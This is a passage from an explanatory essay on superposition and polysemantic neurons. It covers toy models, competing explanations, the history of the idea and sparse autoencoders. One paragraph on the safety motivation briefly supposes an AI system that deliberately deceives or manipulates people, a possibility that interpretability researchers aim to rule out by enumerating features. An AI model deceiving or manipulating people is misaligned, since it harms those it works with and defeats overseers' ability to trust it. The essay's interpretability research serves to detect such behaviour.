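In the linear version, the improvement an extra feature makes to the first term never outweighs the overlap it adds to the second. Sparsity does not help, because a rarer feature causes less interference but is also less useful to represent. With the ReLU, when one feature is present at full strength, the second term becomes the sum of Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the sum, and neither do positive ones that are small enough for the bias to cancel. The remaining errors come mainly from inputs where several features are present at once. If each feature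 is present with probability p, a given pair occurs together with probability p², which shrinks much faster than p as the features become rarer.

The change from one arrangement to another seems abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, and varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The networks ignored the second feature, represented both features in the dimension, or represented only the second, with fairly sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

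Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated parts of the work, and their comments appear in the paper. The Redwood group found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases. He found that the network may also give both features nearly the same direction if they are important and not very sparse, which makes them hard to tell apart.

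### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

Superposition occurs in the basic model, but the model cannot explain why neurons are polysemantic. No activation function acts on the hidden layer h, so the layer has no privileged basis, and nothing makes features align with particular neurons.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When features were present 5 to 8 percent of the time, the five neurons represented eight features, and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. They considered the model significantly flawed, however,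 because the added ReLU did not help with the task and the trained networks bypassed it whenever possible.

Their third model has a task that requires the ReLU. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. The simple solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). By this method, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features, but the researchers gave the network 100. They judged by eye how many features each neuron mixed:

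| How often each feature is present | What the 40 neurons represent |
|---|---|
| Always | One feature each |
| 30% | One feature each |
| 10% | A few neurons are slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A few are highly polysemantic and represent features of low importance |
| 1% | More neurons are polysemantic |
| 0.3% | The polysemantic neurons mix more features |
| 0.1% | All neurons are highly polysemantic |

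Only sparsity changed between these runs, so within the toy model, sparsity turns monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing the sparsity also changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable, so the runs do not measure how much the network gains from superposition.

At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to someone who examined only the inputs that activate it most, as in the studies of language models described earlier.

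The researchers also traced how some neurons compute two absolute values at once. In a simplified version, a neuron has input weights of 2 from feature A and −½ from feature B, and output weights of ½ to the result for A and 2 to the result for B. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's activation is ½. It adds the correct value of 1 to B's result and a small error of ¼ to A's. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2. The neuron adds the correct value of 1 to A's result, but it also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. A second neuron cancels this error by making B's result negative, and the final ReLU sets that negative value to zero.

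Training does not always find solutions of this kind. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about networks with 50 hidden neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported a lower loss than a network would get by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the target also mixed the features together, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed task. With squared error, which the 2022 toy models also used, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Whether a network computes in superposition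 therefore depends on the task and on how training scores errors, as well as on how sparse the features are.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" from their toy models to real networks. They thought that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over, but they were much less certain about the geometry. In a run with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and the researchers suspected that this was at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. They also left open whether the absolute-value task is typical of what networks can compute in superposition.

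### A definition that includes reading the features back

Superposition requires that features can still be told apart, not just that they outnumber the dimensions, since anyone can assign a thousand directions to a plane. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at ⅓ and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon color with red at 1 and green and blue at ⅔. No readout can distinguish these colors if both occur, but if at most two of the three components are ever present at once, each point corresponds to only one color.

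Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, made this requirement part of the definition, and Shi and colleagues adopted it. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero overlap with that of at least one other.
- Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning any function from the activation vector back to the feature values, accounts for at least a share 1 − ε of the variance of every feature in the set, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

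Under this definition, superposition depends on the inputs as well as the weights. The two features that share one number meet the second condition when they are rare enough, but not when they are often active together. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder is enough and non-linear otherwise. The two-feature example is non-linear for any tolerance below one half. The experiments by Prieto and colleagues use correlated features, for which interference can even improve the readout.

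The definition does not require more features than dimensions, because a few features can overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions to keep them apart. Shi and colleagues therefore define the packing degree as the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than dimensions. For the two features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is permitted, and 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below one half.

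Both conditions are about feature directions, not neurons. If two features have orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. The neurons are then polysemantic, but the features are not in superposition because their directions are orthogonal.

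## Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but a layer with few features can have them too. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), an early study of toy models, listed overlapping feature directions as one of the causes of polysemantic neurons.

Lawrence Chan's 2024 essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. According to Chan, most written sources kept the two apart, but many researchers and grantmakers treated them as the same thing, which led to confused research proposals. Some people proposed to "solve" superposition with existing methods for separating the factors behind a dataset. Those methods almost always assume fewer factors than dimensions,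 so they suit cases without superposition. Chan bases this account on personal experience rather than a survey. Still, anyone who equates the two will count every new polysemantic neuron as support for superposition, even if it has another cause.

### Few features in rotated directions

In the simplest case, two orthogonal features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, A and B. If cat faces lie along (0.71, 0.71) and car fronts along (0.71, −0.71), then 0.71A + 0.71B is 1 for a cat face and 0 for a car front, so the next layer can separate them perfectly.

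Even when an activation function favors aligning features with individual neurons, training may end at a solution that is good but not optimal. If features are sparse, two features that share a neuron rarely occur together, so the errors that would separate them are also rare. Chan trained small networks on tasks such as computing the absolute values of sparse inputs, for which one feature per neuron would have given zero loss. With many settings, the networks got stuck at a slightly higher loss. Much wider networks reached zero loss but still had polysemantic neurons. Chan considers this explanation one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

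However, features at exact right angles are hard to reconcile with neuron 4e:55, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If each feature can occur alone, its direction has no negative coordinates, and two such directions are orthogonal only if they share no neurons. Features that share a neuron must therefore overlap, as the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) do. If A and B are the two neurons' outputs, the weighted sum (4A − 2B)/3 still separates these features exactly, giving 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

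To tell this case from superposition, researchers would have to count the features. A linear transformation can give each feature its own axis if there are no more features than dimensions and their directions are independent, but not if there are more features than dimensions. Showing that a layer has more separately readable features than dimensions would therefore rule out a rotation. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of neurons with several labels each would not rule it out, because the list doesn't establish the number of features or the angles between them.

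### Accidents of training

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance when there are plenty of neurons to go round. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network much like the 2022 toy model, with n features and m neurons. Here m is at least as large as n, each training input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty on the total size of the activations. For feature i, it is

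(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + the sum of ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all other features j + λ(|Wᵢ₁| + … + |Wᵢₘ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The initial weights are random, so each feature happens to have its largest weight on some neuron.
2. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights grow and small ones fall to zero, until one neuron represents the feature.
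3. Any two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m.
4. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output keeps the features apart, and nothing pushes either of them off the neuron.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, of which about n²/2m collide. Half of these have opposite signs, which leaves roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this estimate fairly well. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons, and 4 when there are 4,096, or sixteen for every feature. Removing them all by adding neurons would take close to n² neurons.

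The result depends on the setup. One reader predicted that most of these neurons would disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that their assumption that features never do so mattered, but thought it fairly realistic because unrelated features seldom coincide. They also acknowledged that the penalty is not common in practice. Their shared neurons are positive for one feature and negative for the other, whereas 4e:55 is positive for both cats and cars. In their model, training breaks up sharing in which both features are positive. The experiment therefore shows that polysemantic neurons can arise without a shortage of neurons, but not how 4e:55 arose.

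Random noise during training may also cause polysemantic neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, leads a network to store each feature redundantly across several neurons. Individual neurons would then serve several features.

Widening a layer should distinguish accidental polysemanticity from superposition. Once a layer has as many neurons as features, features no longer need to share neurons, but accidental sharing persists. For a trained network, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training briefly. If the sharing was accidental, each copy might take over one feature. That result would not be conclusive, though, because an extra neuron could also separate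 features that were sharing because the layer had too few neurons.

### Neurons that compute a useful mixture

Some calculations are easier if neurons mix their inputs. Chan's example is a network that multiplies two independent numbers, using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight segments. The crudest version replaces the squares with absolute values and computes ½(|x + y| − |x − y|), which takes four neurons:

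| x | y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(−x − y) | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that the first neuron responds to both x and y, and might call it polysemantic. Yet the layer has four neurons for two inputs, and later layers can recover both inputs exactly. Chan trained a four-neuron network on this task, and it learned a similar solution. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the natural features and that the researcher was looking for the wrong ones.

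A network may also use one neuron for a weighted combination of two properties if they nearly always occur together in the training data. Chan suspects that datasets contain many correlations that people overlook, such as traces of particular cameras in photographs.

If a mixture is useful in itself, later neurons should use x + y as a whole. Under superposition, they should treat the two meanings differently and have weights that cancel the unwanted one. To test whether correlated properties explain a neuron's behavior, researchers could retrain the network on data without the correlation and check whether the neuron still responds to both. Chan thinks useful mixtures explain some apparently polysemantic neurons, but not the clearest cases in language models, where the triggers are almost certainly unrelated.

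### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), asked whether neurons with several triggers follow a rule. For each neuron in an image classifier, they searched for the formula, built from labeled concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched where the neuron fired. They scored each formula by dividing the area that it and the neuron both covered by the area that either covered. A neuron that had looked like a bullring detector turned out to detect fields in general.

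They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons, describing each with a formula of up to ten concepts. They judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 percent were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts.

The judgment was necessary because the score cannot distinguish the two groups. Suppose a neuron fires on every cat face, car front and cat leg and on nothing else, and that these fill 40, 35 and 25 areas of equal size. "Cat face" scores 0.40, "cat face or car front" scores 0.75, and "cat face or car front or cat leg" scores 1. The score rises with each added concept, whether or not the concepts are related.

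The share of neurons that appear polysemantic also depends on which activations one examines. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) repeated the inspection on another 128 units, but covered the full range of activation strengths instead of only the highest. About 85 percent of the units fired for unrelated concepts somewhere in that range. Weak activations often covered the surroundings of the object that the neuron detected most strongly, and many of their labels were lists of colors. Much of the increase may therefore reflect responses to the background rather than additional features.

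As with useful mixtures, the neuron's outgoing weights are more informative than the formula describing its activations. A neuron for "dog head facing left or right" is a meaningful combination if later neurons respond the same way to both orientations. If they cancel its response to one orientation, the network probably represents the two orientations as separate features.

### Nonlinear codes

A neuron may also look polysemantic because the network uses a code in which features do not simply add up. For instance, an activation between 0 and 1 could mean "cat" and one above 1 could mean "car". The meaning would then depend on how large the activation is along a direction, so a feature could not simply be a direction, as it could in the explanations above.

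A neuron could also be polysemantic because it is one bit of a binary code. Three neurons that are each on or off can label eight animals, from 000 to 111, and each neuron is on for four of the eight. Someone who studied one neuron would find four animals with nothing in common. Chan doubts that training would find the specific constructions in the theoretical literature, many of which need impractically large or small weights. But he thinks a dense binary code is conceivable when a network has to memorize a lot of evenly distributed data. One could still call each of the eight combinations a feature, since only one animal occurs at a time, but the three bits would be a simpler description, and they need not mean anything to a person. Jake Mendel, who read a draft of Chan's essay, said that existing techniques could not cleanly distinguish such a code from other causes of polysemanticity.

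The most developed nonlinear account is the polytope view, which Sid Black and colleagues proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of its inputs into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Two neurons in a layer typically create four regions, called polytopes, and thousands of neurons in successive layers create an enormous number. Within a polytope, the same neurons are on for every input, so the network just multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Two neighboring polytopes differ in whether a single neuron is on, and the network usually transforms inputs in both in similar ways. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes rather than a direction that means the same thing everywhere.

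They tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

- *A polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning.* When they grouped similar activations, most groups had a single meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. This also worked when they kept only the record of which neurons were on.
- *Boundaries are denser between different kinds of input.* In the trained image classifier, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
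- *Boundaries mark where a direction changes its meaning.* The evidence supported this only in part. As the researchers scaled activations down, they crossed a dense shell of boundaries. Scaling them up also changed the network's answer, but in regions with few boundaries.

The first two results do not favor polytopes over superposition. Small regions of similar activations should have one meaning in any network that treats similar inputs similarly, as Black and colleagues recognized. If cat faces and car fronts were in superposition, their activations would also form separate groups. Superposition also provides a reason for boundaries between features, since a network needs thresholds to suppress interference. In the same experiments, a standard method for finding directions found largely monosemantic ones. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the polytope view justified replacing directions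 that are valid everywhere with an exponential number of regions.

To show that a code is nonlinear, researchers would have to examine how the activations are built up. The code would be nonlinear if the change a feature makes to the activations depended on which other features were present, or if the feature's meaning changed with its strength on ordinary inputs. Showing that a weighted sum fails to recover a property would not be enough, because this can also happen with a linear code, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension.

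### A concept the observer does not recognize

A neuron that seems polysemantic may represent a single concept that the person studying it does not know. A reader of Chan's essay gave the example of a network that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who has not studied thermodynamics sees that a direction becomes more active when the system warms up and when two gases mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but the researcher does not see the connection and calls the direction polysemantic.

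Researchers can test whether a direction represents a single concept by proposing the concept and predicting how the direction will respond to new inputs. For example, a direction that responds to "warm" and "mixing gases" might represent increasing entropy. Entropy also increases when a gas expands into an empty container, even if its temperature stays the same. If the direction responds to that as well, the response supports the single concept, because a mixture of "warm" and "mixing gases" would give no reason to expect it.

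The concept may simply be a word, as in the earlier example of "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tests for this by comparing pairs of sentences in which the word, the meaning, both or neither are the same. In nine language models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, 67 percent of the neurons that reliably detected a particular word responded about equally to its two senses.

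Some of a network's concepts may have no human equivalent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites the view that image classifiers rely on real patterns that people cannot see, which would explain why imperceptible changes to an image can fool the classifiers.

### Which explanations threaten the features claim

Rotated features and accidents of training are both compatible with the claim that features are the units of neural networks. These explanations are more favorable to the circuits program than superposition is, because if a layer has no more features than neurons, its features can in principle be separated exactly.

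Explaining polysemantic neurons by useful mixtures, logical combinations or unfamiliar concepts is also compatible with features being directions and units, provided that x + y or entropy counts as a feature. These explanations cast more doubt on the claim that people can understand features. A defender can also say that any puzzling neuron represents a concept nobody has thought of yet, and nobody can test that reply until the defender names the concept.

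Nonlinear codes are the most serious challenge to these claims about features. If they carry much of a network's computation, the claim that features are directions is false, and so is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. A dense binary code would also undermine the claim that features are the units of the network, because the parts the network works with would not correspond to properties of the input. The polytope view is a milder challenge, since it only implies that a direction with one meaning in one region of activation space may not have the same meaning in another.

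### How much each cause contributes

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network, as Shi and colleagues noted in September 2026. Chan thought superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of polysemanticity, but had no concrete demonstration in 2024 of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model.

The closest available estimate of how many apparently polysemantic neurons have another explanation is for neurons that detect words. When *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for words with several senses, 6.5 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2 lost that label, as did 10.4 percent on average across layers. These figures are conservative because the correction considered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The correction also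 requires texts in which people have marked the sense of each word, so researchers cannot yet apply it to ordinary text.

Larger percentages in the literature usually measure how often neurons respond to several things, regardless of the cause. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class of text. In a film-review dataset, the selections for the two classes overlapped by more than 60 percent. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30 percent, and both classes consist of film reviews, so many of the shared neurons may respond to something the reviews have in common.

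*Incidental polysemanticity* left open whether the finished network is enough to tell accidental sharing of neurons from necessary sharing, or whether researchers also need a record of its training. Even with that record, they would have to know how many features the layer represents. For real networks they have only estimates, which depend on the method used to find the features.

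## From conjecture to working assumption, 2016 to 2026

Superposition became the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons before anyone could count the features in a real network. It gained acceptance in several steps after 2020, only some of which followed new evidence. The idea is older than the circuits program and was not originally proposed to explain polysemantic neurons.

### Distributed codes, sparse coding and word senses

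Connectionists in cognitive science, who modeled thought with networks of simple units, had long held that a network can represent a concept as a pattern across many units. Geoffrey Hinton worked on such distributed representations from the early 1980s. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed storing a structure, such as a sentence, as a sum of vectors, one for each pairing of a word and its role.

Elhage and colleagues point out that "distributed" has more than one meaning. Suppose a group of on-off neurons has to represent one of sixteen items, which come in four shapes and four colors. The group needs sixteen neurons if each item has its own, and eight if four neurons stand for the shapes and four for the colors. It needs only four if each item is assigned a four-digit binary number, with one neuron for each digit. People call both of the smaller codes distributed, but only the binary code uses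 fewer neurons than there are shapes and colors, so it is more similar to superposition. Elhage and colleagues suspect that in some influential early work, "distributed" mainly meant that independent properties were represented separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces today's feature-finding methods to Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on sparse coding in neuroscience. Olshausen and Field looked for a set of small patterns from which they could build natural images, using only a few patterns at a time. The patterns they found resembled those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Neuroscientists usually treat the neurons as the sparse code for the image, whereas interpretability researchers in the circuits program look for a sparse code hidden in the joint activity of a network's neurons.

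The earliest use of the word "superposition" for artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of concerns word embeddings. An embedding method gives each word one vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it, even if the word has several senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

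v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie as clothing) + α₂v(tie as a drawn match) + …

In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences in which it has that sense. They tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They picked two unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either with the same new word, learned a vector for it and compared that vector with the predicted sum. With the embedding method GloVe and 1,000 such pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs it fell to 0.77.

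This was a real test, because the experimenters knew which two meanings each invented word contained. Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding to find the senses of ordinary words. They searched for about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, that could approximate any word's vector by adding up a few of them. A clothing atom, for example, should link one sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket". This work did not concern neurons, because embeddings have no privileged basis.

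Gabriel Goh extended the idea to deeper networks in a 2016 blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*. Goh studied networks that pass an input through a narrow layer, such as one that turns a photograph into a vector and the vector into a caption. Others had already found that some directions in such layers have a meaning. Adding a "smile vector", for instance, makes a generated face smile. Goh conjectured that the whole vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a list with more directions than the vector has dimensions.

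A standard sparse coding algorithm produced directions for sunglasses, facial hair and lighting. It also helped to explain a faulty caption, in which the captioning network left out the toy figures in a photograph even though its vector for the photograph contained a "skateboarder" direction as well as a "keyboard" one. Other results were odder, such as a direction that seemed to mean "four of them" but turned airplanes into knives. Goh closed by asking whether sparse coding was the true model of these vectors or only an approximation. The experiments could not settle this, because the algorithm fits a sparse sum to any data it receives.

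Meanwhile, the researchers who would later study circuits were mostly working with single neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah and others, broke down the activations for a dog's head into parts such as a floppy ear, golden fur and a snout. This method works only where each neuron responds mainly to one feature.

The first version of "Toy Models of Superposition" traced the hypothesis to polysemantic neurons, for which it called superposition "one of the most plausible seeming explanations". A later version begins with Arora and Goh and describes the work on polysemantic neurons as a parallel development. The later account makes the hypothesis look more credible, because an idea that has already worked elsewhere deserves less suspicion than one invented to explain a single anomaly.

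### The car circuit of 2020

The evidence in "Zoom In" came from the car detector mentioned earlier, a neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 whose weights make it respond to windows above wheels. By the standards of the circuits program, this neuron is an ideal example because its weights can be read as a description of a car.

The car neuron feeds into a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues found this surprising, because one would expect the next layer to keep a neuron for cars or to build a detector for something more specific, such as a sports car. The network had a pure car neuron and then mixed its signal with other features, which suggested to them that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". If the network had never separated cars from dogs, polysemantic neurons might just have been hard to avoid.

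"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) suggested that mixing car and dog features in the same neurons saves neurons for more important tasks. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dog, so the network uses many neurons for dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still tell which of the two made those neurons fire, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars. Telling them apart would be harder in a photograph of a dog in a car.

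The circuit shows that the network could detect cars separately, but not that it gained anything by mixing car and dog signals in the same neurons. Training rewards correct answers, not keeping signals in separate neurons, so a car signal could spread over dog neurons by accident if it did little harm there. To establish a benefit, the researchers would have had to prevent the mixing and measure whether the network got worse, or at least show that the layer had more features than neurons. They reported neither, and they hedged the explanation with "presumably" and "we believe".

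The essay was less cautious when it listed superposition among its "circuit motifs", patterns that the researchers had seen "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models. The car circuit was the only example it presented. The essay also used "superposition" for both the observation that a feature is spread over neurons that also have other functions and the explanation that this lets a layer hold more features. Readers could easily take evidence for the observation as evidence for the explanation.

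### Softmax linear units

By the middle of 2022, superposition had become the default explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who were themselves proponents of the hypothesis, wrote in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that researchers often preferred it because it seemed intuitively more compelling than the alternatives, "but there is little evidence". This is the clearest case of the hypothesis gaining standing without new evidence.

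Their paper also supplied some of the missing evidence, almost as a by-product. They wanted language models whose neurons people could understand, so they changed the activation function in the feed-forward layers. The new function multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a competition with the other neurons:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

Because the exponential grows so quickly, large values suppress small ones:

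| Before | After (approximately) |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training should therefore favor features with their own neurons.

The change made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. With it, the models performed as well as ordinary ones within about 5 percent of their size, and their neurons still looked more interpretable.

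To measure the gain, three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 pieces of text that made it fire strongly. The neuron passed if they could find, within a minute or two, one rule that covered at least 80 percent of the strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new design raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and roughly 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33 to 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without the new function scored about halfway between the two designs.

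In a separate, more informal exploration of the new models, the researchers found a neuron for text in base64, a format that encodes data as letters and digits, and three neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But the LayerNorm seemed to let other features back in. When a feature spread across neurons is present alone, the new function makes all the activations small, and the LayerNorm then enlarges them. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand inputs to a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of its weak responses were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the researcher thought the effect was too striking to be an artifact.

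Elhage and colleagues concluded that the new design makes some features easier to see by hiding others. They called the recovery in performance the "first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition over competing hypotheses.

The evidence does seem "circumstantial". If features shared neurons only by accident, a network pushed to separate them should have lost little performance, so the drop counts against that explanation. But the drop could also have come from losing useful mixtures, such as the neurons for x + y and x − y in the multiplication example, which the new function would also suppress. The recovery is ambiguous too, because the researchers originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and that may account for part of the improvement.

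They later warned that the percentages are a poor guide to whether a design produces monosemantic neurons, because the judges looked only at strong responses.

### "Solving superposition"

"Toy Models of Superposition" followed in September 2022 and showed that small networks can learn superposition in training. The first result it lists is that superposition is "a real, observed phenomenon", which is true of its toy models. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues could show only that superposition was consistent with what they already knew. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer, as the theory requires.

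The paper also gave the hypothesis a new role in AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to show that an AI system would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioral tests cannot show this, because nobody can test every situation. But if features are the basic units of the network's computation, researchers with a complete list of them could make claims about everything the network can do. They should still expect to find a deception feature, since a network that represents the world well will also represent deception. But they might be able to show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits.

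With one feature per neuron, researchers could get the list by going through the neurons. Superposition prevents this, so Elhage and colleagues used "a solution to superposition" for any method that makes it possible to enumerate the features. They described three strategies:

- **Train networks without superposition.** In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations is enough, at the price of a higher loss. In language models the price could be steep, because many features are extremely rare. A model may know about a person whose name makes up less than one in a million words of its training text. Designs that switch on only a few blocks of neurons for each input might lower the price, since extra neurons would cost little when idle.
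- **Find the features afterwards.** Researchers leave the network as it is and use sparse coding to search its activations for feature directions. This cannot harm performance, but nobody knows how many directions to look for. For a large model, the search might involve millions of neurons, billions of words and a list a thousand times longer than the number of neurons.
- **Combine the two.** Researchers first reduce superposition in training, then search for the features that still overlap.

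From then on, a research program with a safety goal depended on superposition, although its role in real networks was no better established than before. The goal also assumes the features claim, because if a network has no definite set of features, researchers have nothing to enumerate, however well they handle overlapping directions.

A year later, Anthropic's researchers gave up on the first strategy because they found that neurons could respond to unrelated things even without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported this result in models trained so that only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

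They explained the result with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. Each input has one of four equally common properties, A, B, C and D, and each property calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the right word for A and splits its probability equally among three words for the other inputs. Its average cross-entropy loss, the usual measure for language models, is then ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors a polysemantic neuron, even though the network has no overlapping directions. With other loss functions, such as squared error, the advantage can disappear.

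The leading proponents of superposition had found another cause of polysemantic neurons, in models they had trained themselves. They responded by concentrating on finding features after training, a strategy that relies even more heavily on superposition. The finding could instead have lowered confidence in the hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons had been the main reason to believe it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

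Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. A group led by Lee Sharkey had proposed it in an interim report with the telling title *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The version that Bricken and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x of one layer at each word or word fragment. Their model had one layer of 512 neurons, and they recorded 8 billion vectors.
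2. Compute the activation of each latent, the name for an entry in the autoencoder's list. For latent i this is fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of weights, and b and cᵢ are constants.
3. Rebuild the vector as x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the layer's activation space.
4. Compute the loss, |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).
5. Adjust the weights, directions and constants to reduce the loss, and repeat. From time to time, reset latents that have stopped responding to anything.

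The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate copies. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its strength. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change when a weight changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The directions must have length 1 because training could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would reduce the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

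For example, suppose x is (0.71, 0.71), b is zero, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild x from the first two directions, with activations of 0.71 each, or from the third alone, with an activation of 1. Both copies are equally accurate, but the penalty is 1.42λ for the pair and λ for the single latent, so training favors the single latent. This would be true even if (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the network's real features and just happened to occur together.

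Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. They deliberately chose this fairly weak method because its calculation is similar to that of a layer in the network. More powerful algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot read.

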